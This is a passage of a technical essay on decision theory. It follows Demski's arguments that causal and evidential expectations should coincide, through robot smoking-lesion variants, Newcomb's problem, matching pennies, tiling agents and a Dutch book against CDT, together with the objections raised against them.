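Another problem with the smoking lesion is that if everyone in the story follows EDT, and EDT recommends abstaining, then nobody smokes, with or without the lesion, and the correlation disappears. The forum post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* concludes that the example works only for agents with imperfect introspection. Demski had tried to build a consistent example of that kind in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017).

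His agents are robots in which the part that holds beliefs has no access to the robot's utility function and can't observe the part that calculates utilities. A robot acts on its desires but can learn what they are only from its own actions. Half the robots are smoke-lovers, which value smoking at 10. The other half value it at −1 because of the expense. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes.

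Suppose the robots follow EDT and take every action with at least a small probability ε. Those that dislike smoking do it only with probability ε. If smoke-lovers smoked equally rarely, smoking would be no evidence of a robot's type, and they would all want to smoke. But if they all did, smoking would be a sure sign of impending death, and they would all want to abstain. A commenter calculated that, with equal numbers of each type, smoke-lovers end up smoking about 1.5 times as often as the others, so 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers. A smoke-lover then expects 0.6 × (−100) + 10 = −50 from smoking and about −50 from abstaining, so it is indifferent. A CDT smoke-lover keeps its probability of being on the list at 50%, expects −40 from smoking and −50 from abstaining, and smokes. CDT does better here because the hunter kills every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes.

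Johannes Treutlein replied with payoffs for which the same ignorance leads CDT to the worse choice. His robots don't mind dying. Smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter then kills, but −90 to one that survives, because it becomes terribly ill. Abstaining is worth 0, and the other robots have no reason ever to smoke. A CDT smoke-lover that thinks itself equally likely to be either type expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 from smoking, so it abstains. An EDT smoke-lover correctly reasons that only smoke-lovers smoke, so it is sure to die if it smokes, and smoking is worth 10 to it.

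Another commenter defended CDT's answer with the example of a magic sword that helps good people and curses evil ones. Someone who can't tell which they are, and who lives among mostly evil people, seems wise to leave the sword alone. If they notice a warm feeling at the thought of using it, they have learned something about themselves, but the robots can't notice such things. This is a reasonable account of what the robot should do with the information it has. But Treutlein's example undermines the idea that CDT is the general remedy for not knowing oneself, because CDT works in one version and fails in the other. Demski turned to agents that do know themselves.

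### A theorem about known strategies

Demski thought that many comparisons of the two theories were unfair, because people gave CDT a causal story and EDT a set of correlations without checking that one could produce the other. He therefore gave both agents the same *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it directly, with probabilities attached. The CDT agent reads the arrows as causes, and the EDT agent uses only the probabilities. His proof from 2017 relies on four assumptions, which *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* (2018) restates:

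- Both agents use the same network. It includes the decision D, which is the set of probabilities the agent settles on for its actions (a *mixed strategy*), and the action A that results.
- Every strategy gives each action at least some small probability ε.
- The agent knows which strategy it has settled on. This is Jeffrey's ratifiability applied to strategies.
- Nothing except D influences A directly. Demski calls this implementability, because it means that the agent really can randomise as it intends.

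In the proof below, let d be the known strategy, and let h be a complete description of everything that isn't causally downstream of the action, including whether the agent has a lesion.

1. Since only D influences A directly, h makes no difference to the probability of an action once the agent knows d. So P(a | d, h) = P(a | d).
2. By Bayes' theorem, P(h | a, d) = P(a | d, h) × P(h | d) / P(a | d), which by step 1 equals P(h | d). The division is allowed because P(a | d) is at least ε. The action therefore carries no news about hidden causes, and statisticians would say that the decision *screens off* the action from them.
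3. The conditional expectation edt(a) is the sum, over every h, of P(h | a, d) × E(U | a, h, d).
4. The causal expectation cdt(a) cuts the arrow into A and leaves the probabilities of hidden causes as they were. It is the sum, over every h, of P(h | d) × E(U | a, h, d).
5. By step 2 the two sums have the same weights, so edt(a) = cdt(a).

Each agent may give an action more than the minimum probability only if no other action has a higher expectation. Because the expectations agree, the same strategies are stable for both agents. If several are stable, the two agents could still settle on different ones.

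In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor can foresee the agent's strategy but not its random draws, and the agent knows it will almost certainly take both boxes. If a rare random draw makes it take one box instead, it learns nothing more about the predictor. Its conditional expectation for one box therefore falls from $990,000 to the causal figure of $10,000, and it prefers both. For the same reason, it defects against an identical program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, provided the two programs draw their random numbers separately. The theorem therefore does not support those who favor EDT because it takes one box. Demski thought that agents with enough introspection have basically one notion of counterfactual, and that problems like these call for other methods, such as updateless reasoning.

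### How much the theorem assumes

The minimum probability ε is the easiest assumption to relax. Jessica Taylor had proposed defining the conditional expectation of an action that an agent never takes as the limit over a series of agents that take it more and more rarely. With the $5 and $10 bills, every agent in the series gets $10 when it takes the $10, so the limit is $10 even for an agent that never takes it. The method gives sensible answers only if the agents in the series take the action at random. If they take it only when a cosmic ray has damaged them, the damage lowers the limit.

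Perfect self-knowledge is a strong assumption too, but Demski showed that causal and evidential expectations get closer as the agent's uncertainty about its own strategy shrinks. Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the stakes. Suppose the agent knows each probability in its strategy to within 1%. Its action can then shift the odds on a hidden fact by about 2%. If the agent thought the opaque box was equally likely to be full or empty, this shift would change the probability of the million by half a percentage point. That change is worth about $5,000, which could outweigh the $1,000 in the other box.

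Demski considers implementability the shakiest of the four. It fails if a predictor foresees even the random draws, because the prediction is then correlated with the action even when the strategy is known. Demski responds that the causal arrows in such problems are usually wrong, and that the agent should treat the prediction as an effect of its action. An agent that experimented would find that the prediction changed whenever its action did, as an effect would.

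A commenter objected by imagining two distant copies of a deterministic agent with the same information. Their actions are perfectly correlated, but they can't each be an effect of the other. Demski answered that he meant logical causation, not physical causation, and that an agent should think of itself as controlling its perfect copy. This keeps the two theories in agreement, but it requires a causal decision theorist who starts with physical causes to change their account of causation to match the correlations, which they could reasonably refuse to do.

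Demski lost confidence soon after proving the theorem. He had expected to say that if an EDT agent can't learn about a causal relation by experimenting, the relation is probably wishful thinking. A discussion of XOR Blackmail, a problem about a letter from someone who can predict the agent's reply, convinced him that some causal relations seem real even though an EDT agent could never learn about them by experimenting. In 2018 he still thought the arguments for agreement made other positions difficult but not impossible to hold.

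### Counterfactuals that experience keeps correcting

His next argument, in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (abramdemski, 2018), needs no causal diagram. He starts from the requirement that counterfactuals map the actual world to itself, and extends it to learning agents by proposing that nobody should be able to systematically correct an agent's counterfactuals.

He models the principle on logical induction, where no efficient trader can keep profiting from the same mistake. When an agent repeatedly faces similar situations, its counterfactual expectation for the action it takes shouldn't keep differing from the result. This is a stronger requirement than the permissive theory's axiom, under which an agent must give up a false counterfactual after acting on it but can enter the next round with the same expectation.

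A version of the game of matching pennies shows how this can happen. Two players each show one side of a coin, and the agent gets 1 if the sides match and 0 if they differ. The opponent looks at the agent's coin before choosing, so the agent always gets 0. The agent evaluates its options, however, by holding the opponent's coin fixed and supposing that it had shown the other side, which would have won. Let h be the agent's probability that it will show heads, in which case the opponent will show tails. Then

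- cdt(heads) = 1 − h
- cdt(tails) = h
- edt(heads) = edt(tails) = 0

The agent prefers whichever side it thinks it is less likely to show, so it ends up close to h = 1/2 and expects a payoff of 1/2 from either side. It gets 0 in every round, but its expectations never change, because each loss also seems to be evidence that the other side would have won.

Now let the agent sit out for a certain 1/4. The opponent's coin must show one side or the other, so cdt(heads) and cdt(tails) add up to 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The agent therefore never sits out. It keeps turning down 1/4 for an imaginary 1/2 and gets nothing, while an EDT agent takes the 1/4. (Demski's last sentence on the example has the EDT agent chasing the 1/2, but this must be a slip for CDT, since the EDT agent expects 0 from playing.)

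A causal decision theorist could fairly object that the example's fault lies in the counterfactuals its formal set-up supplies. The opponent moves after seeing the agent's coin, so the agent's choice physically causes the opponent's, and ordinary CDT would also expect 0. But the objection doesn't apply if the opponent is a reliable predictor that puts down its coin first. The agent's choice then can't affect that coin, just as it can't affect Death's location in Death in Damascus, and ordinary CDT does expect 1/2.

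Eisenstat describes cases like this as unfair environments, in which no agent can do well because the payoffs depend on which action it takes. Demski blames the counterfactuals. The option of sitting out supports Demski's view, because an agent with different expectations would get 1/4 in the same environment. A causalist can still reply that cdt(heads) was never meant to forecast what happens when the agent shows heads. The CDT agent knows the correct forecast, which is 0, but doesn't use it to choose. The principle alone won't persuade anyone who finds that acceptable, but Demski also found a way to turn the mistake into a guaranteed loss of money.

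### The collapse lemma

Demski noticed a similar line of thought in academic philosophy. Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* discusses a lemma from the paper in which Gibbard and Harper formulated causal decision theory with counterfactuals. By this lemma, once an agent learns that it does a, its probability for "if I were to do a, s would happen" becomes the ordinary conditional probability P(s | a). The proof needs only one of the two assumptions that extend Bradley's result to any agent, namely that when a is true, the counterfactual is true exactly when s is.

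Fusco applies the lemma to an example by the philosopher Andy Egan. Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator, and wants to do so only if she will hit him. A certain brain lesion causes both murderous tendencies and bad aim. Mary is fairly confident that she doesn't have the lesion, and so is confident that if she were to shoot, she would hit. But shooting would be evidence that she has it. Suppose the lesion has a probability of 10%, that she would shoot with probability 90% if she had it and 1% otherwise, and that her shots hit 10% of the time with it and 90% without. Her probability for "if I were to shoot, I would hit" is then 82%. Given that she shoots, she is about 91% likely to have the lesion, and her probability for the conditional drops to about 17%.

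Egan argued that Mary should use the lower figure because it is the one she will have when she knows more. He wanted a theory that gives this answer and still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The lemma is a problem for him because the lower figure is the conditional probability, and a theory that always uses conditional probabilities is EDT.

One objection is that Gibbard and Harper's semantics requires a fact about how a fair coin would have landed if someone had flipped it. Lewis thought there was no such fact, and replaced claims about what would happen with claims about what the chances would be. Fusco proves that the collapse also occurs for claims about chances. She suggests that a causalist could dismiss Egan's argument as the same appeal to evidence that causalists reject in Newcomb's problem, but she prefers to question whether agents should revise their beliefs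 in such counterfactuals by conditioning.

The lemma does not settle whether an agent should choose by the beliefs it has before acting or those it would have afterwards. In matching pennies, the agent at first gives probability 1/2 to "if I showed heads, I would win". Once it learns that it shows heads, it gives this probability 0. The non-correctability principle requires the earlier belief to match the later one, at least for actions the agent keeps taking.

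### Agents that would not replace themselves

Agents that can rewrite their own code provide a more practical reason to want this match. *Tiling* means that an agent keeps its way of making decisions when it designs its successor. Eisenstat proved a limited result of this kind for agents that use logical induction. In the long run, such an agent expects to do at least as well by making its own choices over any fixed number of steps as by following any efficiently computable plan.

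The proof assumes that the agent expects the same utility from "whatever I am about to do" as from the specific action it takes. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so in a single step it expects at least as much utility from that action as from the rival plan's action. By the assumption, the same is true of acting as it normally does. Eisenstat then extends the argument step by step, using the agent's trust in its future expectations.

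The assumption fails in matching pennies. The agent expects 0 from whatever it is about to do, but 1/2 from a plan of always showing heads. It would therefore rather be a program that always shows heads, although the opponent would beat that program every time too.

Alex Appel used the same assumption in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018), where an agent chooses both an action and the program that will act next. Appel argues that an agent that maximises expected utility will keep choosing successors that do so too, under three further conditions:

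- The environment doesn't punish the agent for being the kind of program it is.
- The agent can work out what rival programs would do and copy them. If an environment rewards a dance that the agent only half remembers, it may want to turn into a program that knows the steps, unless it can compute the next step for itself.
- The agent trusts its future beliefs in a certain way.

A commenter disputed the last condition, and Appel became less sure of it. The proof also needs exact equalities, which logical inductors reach only in the limit. It fails if the agent explores, but without exploration the agent's conditional expectations may be undefined or absurd. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

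The shared assumption holds if counterfactual and conditional expectations agree. An agent's overall expectation is the average of its conditional expectations, weighted by how likely it is to take each action. If cdt(a) = edt(a) for every action it might take, its overall expectation is also the weighted average of its counterfactual expectations. An agent that always picks the action with the highest counterfactual expectation can be unsure what it will do only if the top actions are nearly tied, and then the average is nearly equal to the expectation for each of them.

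An agent can also meet the assumption without agreement if it can predict its own action, since its overall expectation then already takes that action into account. But no design can guarantee accurate self-prediction, because someone could offer the agent $100 minus an amount that grows with how strongly it expected to take the action it takes. The differences between the two kinds of expectation could also cancel out. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go left or right, with edt(left) = 0.2, edt(right) = 0.6, and a counterfactual expectation of 0.4 for each. Its overall expectation is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, which equals its counterfactual expectation for either action. Demski thought this possibility odd but had no strong argument against it. The non-correctability principle excludes it, since this agent would repeatedly find that going left brings 0.2 instead of 0.4.

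These arguments all concern actions that the agent keeps taking, so they don't apply to an agent that always takes the $5 and believes the $10 is worthless. Two agents could each be right about the results of what they do and still make opposite choices. To address this, Demski considered requiring a CDT agent's counterfactuals to be the limit of those it would have if it took every action occasionally, much as game theorists test an equilibrium by letting players make rare mistakes. He admitted he had no independent reason for this requirement.

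## How does the Dutch book work?

A Dutch book avoids the dispute over whether cdt(a) is meant as a forecast, because it depends only on what the agent would pay for certain bets. In October 2018, Demski (writing as abramdemski) guessed that a bookmaker could exploit a difference between counterfactual and conditional expectations by offering one bet in the same act as the agent's choice and another right after it. He didn't have the details yet, but he had found an example by January 2019.

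### Betting on survival in Damascus

Demski's sketch, in *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), returns to Death in Damascus. Death predicts perfectly, and the journey to Aleppo is free this time. A CDT agent stays or flees with probability 0.5 each, and while it is choosing it expects to survive with probability 0.5 whichever it does. The bookmaker makes it two offers:

1. As it chooses, the agent may add a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if it survives. Its options are now to stay, to flee, to stay and bet, or to flee and bet. By causal reasoning the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so the agent takes it.
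2. Immediately after the agent acts, and before it learns anything else, the bookmaker offers it 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent now takes its own action into account, sees no chance of surviving, and accepts.

| | Agent dies | Agent survives |
|---|---|---|
| Side bet | −1 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| Second deal | 0.5 | 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent loses 0.5 whatever happens, even if Death makes a mistake. An EDT agent would refuse the side bet, accept the second deal and finish 0.5 ahead.

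The CDT agent takes the side bet even if it foresees all this, because the bookmaker makes the second offer either way. While choosing, the agent thinks it has an even chance of surviving, so it expects the second deal to cost it 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. It also knows that it will accept that deal a moment later. It therefore expects to lose 1 if it skips the side bet, but only 0.5 if it takes it. It would prefer to stop itself from accepting the second deal, but Demski assumes that it can't.

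Others were working on similar ideas. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* examines a case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which the agent also acts first and bets afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) presents another *diachronic* Dutch book, one whose bets come at different times. Demski expected his sketch to lead to a fairly general theorem, and in *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* (2019) he asked other forum members what the theorem should assume and where it might fail.

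### Moving the first bet earlier

Alex Appel had already found a case where the sketch seemed to fail. An agent can go left, worth 0, or right, worth −10. It nearly always goes left unless a cosmic ray strikes and sends it right, and a strike reduces its payoff by another 1,000. Its counterfactual expectation for going right is about −10, because a strike is very unlikely. Its conditional expectation is about −1,010, because if it goes right, a ray has almost certainly struck it.

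To exploit this difference with a bet placed after the act, the bookmaker first has to get the agent to go right. Appel considered a side bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right unharmed. By causal reasoning, going right with the bet is worth −10 + 12 − 1 = 1, so the agent now prefers to go right. But once the agent goes right because of this preference, doing so is no longer evidence of a ray, so the side bet removes the difference that the bookmaker wanted to exploit.

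Demski replied by moving both bets earlier, so that the first comes before the choice and the second during it. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million, and the agent otherwise goes right only one time in a billion, to explore. Before the choice, the bookmaker offers a bet that costs one millionth of a unit and pays 2 units if the agent goes right and a ray has struck. The bet is worth about two millionths, so the agent buys it. During the choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for a tenth of a millionth. The agent is about to go left, which would make the bet worthless, so it sells, for a total loss of nine-tenths of a millionth. These bets are far too small to make going right attractive, so the original difference in expectations remains.

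### The general argument

In 2020, Demski used the same order of bets in a general argument. It covers any decision problem with an action a for which cdt(a) and edt(a) differ, provided the agent assigns that action a positive probability P(a). Let U be the agent's utility excluding the bets.

The bookmaker draws up a contract, B. If the agent does a, B pays its holder

(cdt(a) − U) × s

where s is +1 if cdt(a) is greater than edt(a), and −1 if it is smaller. If the agent does anything else, B pays nothing. The contract treats cdt(a) as a fixed number, so only U is unknown. If the payment comes out negative, the holder owes that amount to the bookmaker. Someone who buys B is betting that the counterfactual expectation is wrong, and that the truth lies in the direction of the conditional expectation.

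**Before the choice**, the agent works out what B is worth. With probability P(a) it will do a, and given that it does, it expects U to be edt(a). The value of B is therefore

P(a) × (cdt(a) − edt(a)) × s = P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)|

This value is always positive, because s has the same sign as the difference. The bookmaker chooses a positive number d such that 2d is less than this value, and sells B to the agent for 2d.

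**During the choice**, the bookmaker offers to buy B back for d. Every original action now comes in two versions, one in which the agent keeps B and one in which it sells. The agent compares them by their counterfactual expectations:

- Supposing it does a, it expects U to be cdt(a). B is then worth (cdt(a) − cdt(a)) × s = 0.
- Supposing it does anything else, B is void and worth 0.

Selling B brings in d in both cases, so the agent sells it whatever else it does. The agent paid 2d, got d back and no longer holds the contract, so it has lost d whatever happens. The bookmaker doesn't need to know which action the agent will take. The bets also give the agent no reason to change its action, since selling adds the same d to every option.

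The factor of two is only a convenience. The Dutch book works with any purchase price below the value of B and any buy-back price strictly between zero and the purchase price. The bookmaker can therefore bring the agent's loss as close as it likes to P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)|.

In Death in Damascus, let survival be worth 10 and death 0. Suppose the predictor is perfect, travelling has no disutility, and P(stay) = 0.5. Then cdt(stay) = 0.5 × 10 = 5 and edt(stay) = 0, so s is +1. If the agent stays, B pays 5 − U, which is 5 if the agent dies and −5 if it lives.

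Before the choice, the agent is sure that it will die if it stays, so B is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to it, and it buys B for 2. During the choice, if it supposes that it stays, it gives itself an even chance of living, which makes B worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0. If it supposes that it flees, B is void. B is worth nothing to it in either case, so it sells B for 1.

| | Net result if it keeps B | Net result if it sells B |
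|---|---|---|
| It stays and dies | −2 + 5 = 3 | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| It flees and dies | −2 | −2 + 1 = −1 |

If the agent had kept B, it would have made 0.5 on average, as it expected when it bought the contract. Instead, it loses 1 for certain. In the cases where it stays, the contract it sold for 1 was sure to pay 5.

### Why the contract has two values

A reader asked Demski why the agent should use its conditional expectation before acting and its counterfactual expectation while acting. He answered that rational agents bet according to their beliefs. When the agent buys B, it isn't yet deciding whether to stay. It treats its coming choice as an uncertain event, like the weather, and predicts that Death will be wherever it goes. But keeping or selling B is part of the choice itself, and a counterfactual decision theorist evaluates every part of a choice by counterfactual supposition.

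The agent can follow CDT at both moments. When it considers buying B, it supposes that it buys B and leaves everything else as it was, including the correlation between its later action and Death's location. When it considers staying in Damascus, it supposes that it stays, and this supposition removes the correlation. Its beliefs about Death need not change between the two decisions. An EDT agent would keep the correlation both times, so it would never give up the contract for 1 if it was going to stay.

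In Demski's 2020 version, the agent values B as if it were going to keep it. An agent that foresaw the buy-back would refuse to buy B, because doing so would cost it 1. The bookmaker can overcome this refusal with the device from the 2019 sketch. During the choice, it pays the agent 1 for promising to pay out whatever B pays, whether or not the agent bought B earlier. The agent knows it will accept, because at that moment the promise will seem to cost nothing. But beforehand it expects the promise to cost 2.5, for a net loss of 1.5. If it first buys B for 2, the contract and the promise cancel out, and it loses only 1. Even an agent with foresight therefore buys B, unless it can prevent itself from making the promise.

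### How much the agent loses

For a given difference in expectations, the most the bookmaker can extract is proportional to the probability of the action. In Newcomb's problem, this amount can fall quickly. The contract also works in the other direction there, because the conditional expectation of taking one box is higher than cdt(one box). B therefore pays U − cdt(one box) if the agent takes one box.

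With the 99% accurate predictor, the conditional expectation of taking one box is always $990,000, while the causal expectation depends on the probability the agent assigns to taking one box.

| Probability of taking one box | Causal expectation of one box | Value of B before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $245,000 |
| 0.01 | $19,800 | $9,702 |
| 0.0001 | $10,098 | About $98 |

Further down the table, the gap between the two expectations grows, but the value of B falls toward zero because the agent is less likely to take one box. If the agent were certain that it would not take one box, it would pay nothing for B, and the bookmaker could not make money from the agent in this way.

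On the classical view, any sure loss reveals an inconsistency, so losing $98 is as bad as losing $245,000. Logical induction forbids only losses that grow without limit. Demski suggests that a decision theory built on this standard might allow larger and longer-lasting differences for less probable actions. An agent that is nearly sure to take both boxes could then hold the causal view of the single box and lose very little.

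### What the Dutch book establishes

The conclusion is that an agent is open to this Dutch book unless cdt(a) = edt(a) for every action a that it gives positive probability just before choosing. If the two expectations are equal, B is worth nothing before the choice, and the agent won't pay for it. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treats an agent whose expectations agree as safe from Dutch books, but the derivation shows only that this contract fails against it. Critics have questioned the argument's assumption that the bets don't change the agent's probabilities for its actions.

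The derivation requires only that the agent use its counterfactual expectations to value the contract while it is choosing. It does not depend on physical causation, so an agent that reasons with logical counterfactuals is under the same constraint as one that reasons about causes.

The argument also applies to probabilities. The bookmaker can replace U with a quantity that is 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, so the two expectations become the agent's counterfactual and conditional probabilities for that event. The same steps then show that these probabilities must also be equal, provided the agent is willing to bet on the event. An agent in Damascus can't avoid the Dutch book by changing how much it values survival, because the bookmaker can bet directly on whether it survives.

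In 2019 Demski concluded that CDT should equal EDT, so an account of causation would have to include logical correlations. In 2020 he stressed that the argument does not favour EDT over a counterfactual theory. It requires an agent's counterfactual expectations to equal its conditional expectations, but the agent can meet this requirement without computing the former from conditional probabilities. Demski thinks another thought experiment, Troll Bridge, strongly favours such an agent over one that simply uses its conditional expectations.

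The constraint still restricts counterfactuals more than it restricts conditional probabilities. In Damascus, the agent can't restore agreement by deciding that Death is a poor predictor, because Death's record is evidence against that. The agent has to lower cdt(stay) from 5 to 0 instead. In Newcomb's problem, if the conditional expectations are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, coherent counterfactual expectations must match them, and the agent takes one box. But if the agent knows its own strategy, and the predictor can foresee that strategy but not the random draws, the agent's conditional expectations already equal its causal ones. It can then take both boxes, and the bookmaker can't exploit it with B.

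The Dutch book argument is Demski's main reason for rejecting the permissive theory, which lets a rational agent's two expectations differ even for actions it may well take. Eisenstat favoured such a theory for some time but came to accept the argument. Both now prefer a more restrictive version.

Demski has been less sure how much a Dutch book should count for by itself. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), he described it as an argument about dynamic consistency, meaning whether an agent's earlier and later choices fit together. Both CDT and EDT violate dynamic consistency in some problems, and he wondered why one violation by CDT should settle the question. He thought the real reason for agreement was closer to the idea that had led him to the Dutch book, that a learning agent should eventually correct any predictable error in its counterfactual expectations.

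## Do the objections defeat the Dutch book?

Most of Demski's critics don't dispute that an agent should avoid a certain loss, but they doubt that a sensible counterfactual decision theorist would make both trades, buying the contract B for 2d before it chooses and selling it back for d as it chooses. They are right about some agents. The Dutch book works only against an agent that is unsure what it will do because it has not yet decided. It fails if the uncertainty comes from random exploration, from news the agent expects to receive or from a malfunction. An agent in Death in Damascus is unsure because it is undecided, and in that case the argument survives nearly every objection.

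### Actions the agent is sure it won't take

The Dutch book doesn't work on an action with probability zero, because B is then worth nothing to the agent before the choice and edt(a) is undefined. A defender of CDT could argue that this exception covers almost every action. A rational agent knows how it ranks its options, so it should be able to work out which one it ranks highest, and then give that action probability 1 and the others 0. For such an agent, the Dutch book shows only that cdt(a) = edt(a) for the action it takes. Causalists can accept this, because supposing something you already believe shouldn't change anything. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that is certain it will take both boxes can still believe that taking the single box would yield $10,000, or any other sum.

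This defence doesn't work in Damascus, because a CDT agent that became sure of either action would switch to the other. The agent therefore can't be certain of what it will do, so the bookmaker can sell it B. Demski also doubts that realistic agents are usually certain of their choices. A logical inductor, for instance, is not certain of its own prices, so it may not know in advance which action will have the highest expectation.

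Demski also tried to extend the argument to the zero-probability case. Suppose we fill in the missing conditional expectation, for example by taking the limit over agents that perform the action more and more rarely. The bookmaker now pays the agent a cent to accept a bet that is void unless the agent takes one box. The bet pays the agent $1 if the opaque box is full and costs it $1 if the box is empty. If the agent takes one box, the bet is worth $0.99 − $0.01 = $0.98 by the filled-in conditional expectation, but −$0.98 by causal reasoning. So when the agent supposes that it takes one box, it would rather pay $0.50 to cancel the bet than keep it.

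The agent then takes both boxes, the bet is void, and it keeps its cent. Demski concedes that this is not a Dutch book, but he finds it moderately damning that a CDT agent would rather take one box and lose money on the two deals than simply take one box. The result seems less damning than that, because any agent certain that it won't take one box will accept a cent to make any bet conditional on taking one box, including a bet that would then lose it $100. An EDT agent with filled-in conditionals would accept the bet too and, supposing that it took one box, would also pay $50 to escape it. CDT and EDT agents disagree only over bets that look good conditionally and bad causally, which is the disagreement that the Dutch book was supposed to settle.

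### Exploration and expected news

Alex Mennen, a commenter on Demski's 2020 argument, asked where a deterministic agent's positive probabilities come from. One possible source is forced exploration. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem prefers both boxes but takes one box 1% of the time at random, and the predictor foresees even these random choices with 99% accuracy. B pays $970,200 on average if the agent takes one box, so before the choice it is worth $9,702, as in the ordinary problem, and the agent buys it for $9,000.

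When the time comes to choose, the agent most prefers to take both boxes and sell B for $4,500. But in the 1% of cases where it explores, it doesn't get to choose, and we can suppose that it then keeps the contract.

| | Probability | Average result of the bets |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes and sells B | 0.99 | −9,000 + 4,500 = −$4,500 |
| Explores, takes one box and keeps B | 0.01 | −9,000 + 970,200 = $961,200 |

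The agent gains $5,157 on average, so this is not a Dutch book. The agent usually loses money on B for the same reason people usually lose money on insurance.

Demski's reply depends on what "decision theory" means. Philosophers usually mean a norm, a claim about which choices are rational, and a norm applies even to agents that don't follow it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute often mean an algorithm, and by "a CDT agent" they mean one that runs it. Logical induction includes both a criterion that rules out some kinds of exploitation and an algorithm that meets it. In Mennen's example, CDT as a norm still ranks "take one box and sell" above "take one box and keep", and "take both and sell" above "take both and keep". The exploring agent avoids a guaranteed loss only because it sometimes departs from this advice. Demski therefore holds that CDT recommends a Dutch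 book even though this agent escapes one.

He adds that causalists are badly placed to object to being judged by their advice to other agents, because they rely on the same idea to defend the smoking lesion problem. It is hard to say how agents that follow CDT or EDT could face that problem, and causalists answer that a decision theory must advise everyone. But the method is disputed more widely. The philosopher Will MacAskill criticises functional decision theory using a bomb case that its followers would hardly ever face, and Nate Soares, a co-author of the theory, rejects that way of arguing.

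Mennen has an answer even if we treat CDT as a norm. The agent can decide in advance whether to keep B if exploration makes it take one box. In making this decision, it treats exploration as a chance event that the predictor has probably foreseen, rather than supposing that it takes one box. Given that event, it expects B to pay $970,200, so under CDT it should not sell B for $4,500. CDT's recommendation is sound for the choice this agent faces, while the ranking Demski cites applies to an agent that can decide to take one box.

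Forced exploration is therefore a poor source of the probabilities Demski needs, and he has come to rely on it less. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he prefers voluntary experiments. An agent that takes one box as a voluntary experiment does so because it ranked that option highest, and it also sells B. The chicken rule in its original form is another source of these probabilities. It prevents an agent with a sound proof system from proving which action it will take. If the agent also gives probability zero only to what it has disproved, every action keeps some probability even if the agent never acts at random.

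Mennen's other possible source is information that the agent expects to receive before it acts. Suppose someone will hear a perfectly accurate weather forecast and then decide whether to go for a walk. A walk is worth 10 in sunshine and −10 in rain, staying at home is worth 0, and sunshine and rain are equally likely. Before the forecast, cdt(walk) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. But the person will walk only if the forecast is good, so edt(walk) = 10. This difference is not irrational. The contract pays U if the person walks, so it is worth 5 before the forecast, and the person buys it for 4. If the forecast is good, the person keeps the contract, which will pay 10. If the forecast is bad, the person stays at home and sells it for 2. The person is equally likely to gain 6 or lose 2.

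The bookmaker could instead base the contract on the value of cdt(walk) after the forecast. But the person walks only when that value is 10 and the walk is worth 10, so this contract never pays anything and nobody would buy it. Demski has to compare the two expectations after all the news has arrived, immediately before the choice, as he says in reply to Mennen. This restriction doesn't weaken his argument in Damascus, where no news arrives and the agent is still undecided.

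### Cosmic rays and involuntary movements

Alex Appel's cosmic-ray case is harder for Demski. In this case, almost nothing except a cosmic ray makes the agent go right. With Demski's figures, the probability that a ray has struck the agent is about 99.9% conditional on the agent going right, but it stays at one in a million under a causal supposition that the agent goes right.

In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski answers with two sets of bets. In the first set, the agent agrees before the choice to lose 0.01 if it goes right and to gain 0.02 if it goes right and a ray has struck. Given that it goes right, the agent values this bet at about 0.01. During the choice, the bookmaker offers to pay the agent 0.001 if it goes right, in return for 0.02 if it goes right and a ray has struck. By causal reasoning, the ray is so unlikely that the agent considers this a good deal. With both bets, the agent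 loses 0.009 if it goes right, whether or not a ray has struck. But it loses nothing if it goes left, as it nearly always does, so Demski looks for a better set of bets.

In his second attempt, the agent buys a ticket for a millionth of a unit and can sell it for a tenth of a millionth. The ticket pays 2 if the agent goes right and a ray has struck. Demski's conclusion that the agent sells at a loss is correct if the agent supposes that it goes left, because the ticket is then worthless. But if the agent supposes that it goes right, it still gives the ray a one-in-a-million chance, so the ticket is worth two millionths, twenty times the bookmaker's offer. CDT therefore ranks "go right and keep the ticket" above "go right and sell it", and the loss is not guaranteed because a ticket that the agent keeps might pay 2.

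The bookmaker can't fix this by offering more. Since every ray sends the agent right, the ticket is worth two millionths before the choice as well. The agent won't pay more than that for it, and won't sell for less if it supposes that it goes right. The payoffs have to change, as they do in Demski's general contract, which makes the holder pay when the counterfactual expectation proves too pessimistic. Here it is enough to add a clause that the holder owes two millionths if the agent goes right and no ray has struck. By causal reasoning:

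- supposing the agent goes right, the ticket is worth 0.000001 × 2 − 0.999999 × 0.000002, which is practically zero
- supposing it goes left, the ticket is void

The agent now sells the ticket for a tenth of a millionth in either case. The new clause hardly affects the ticket's value before the choice, because the agent so rarely goes right without a ray. The agent still pays a millionth for the ticket, so it loses nine-tenths of a millionth whichever option it selects.

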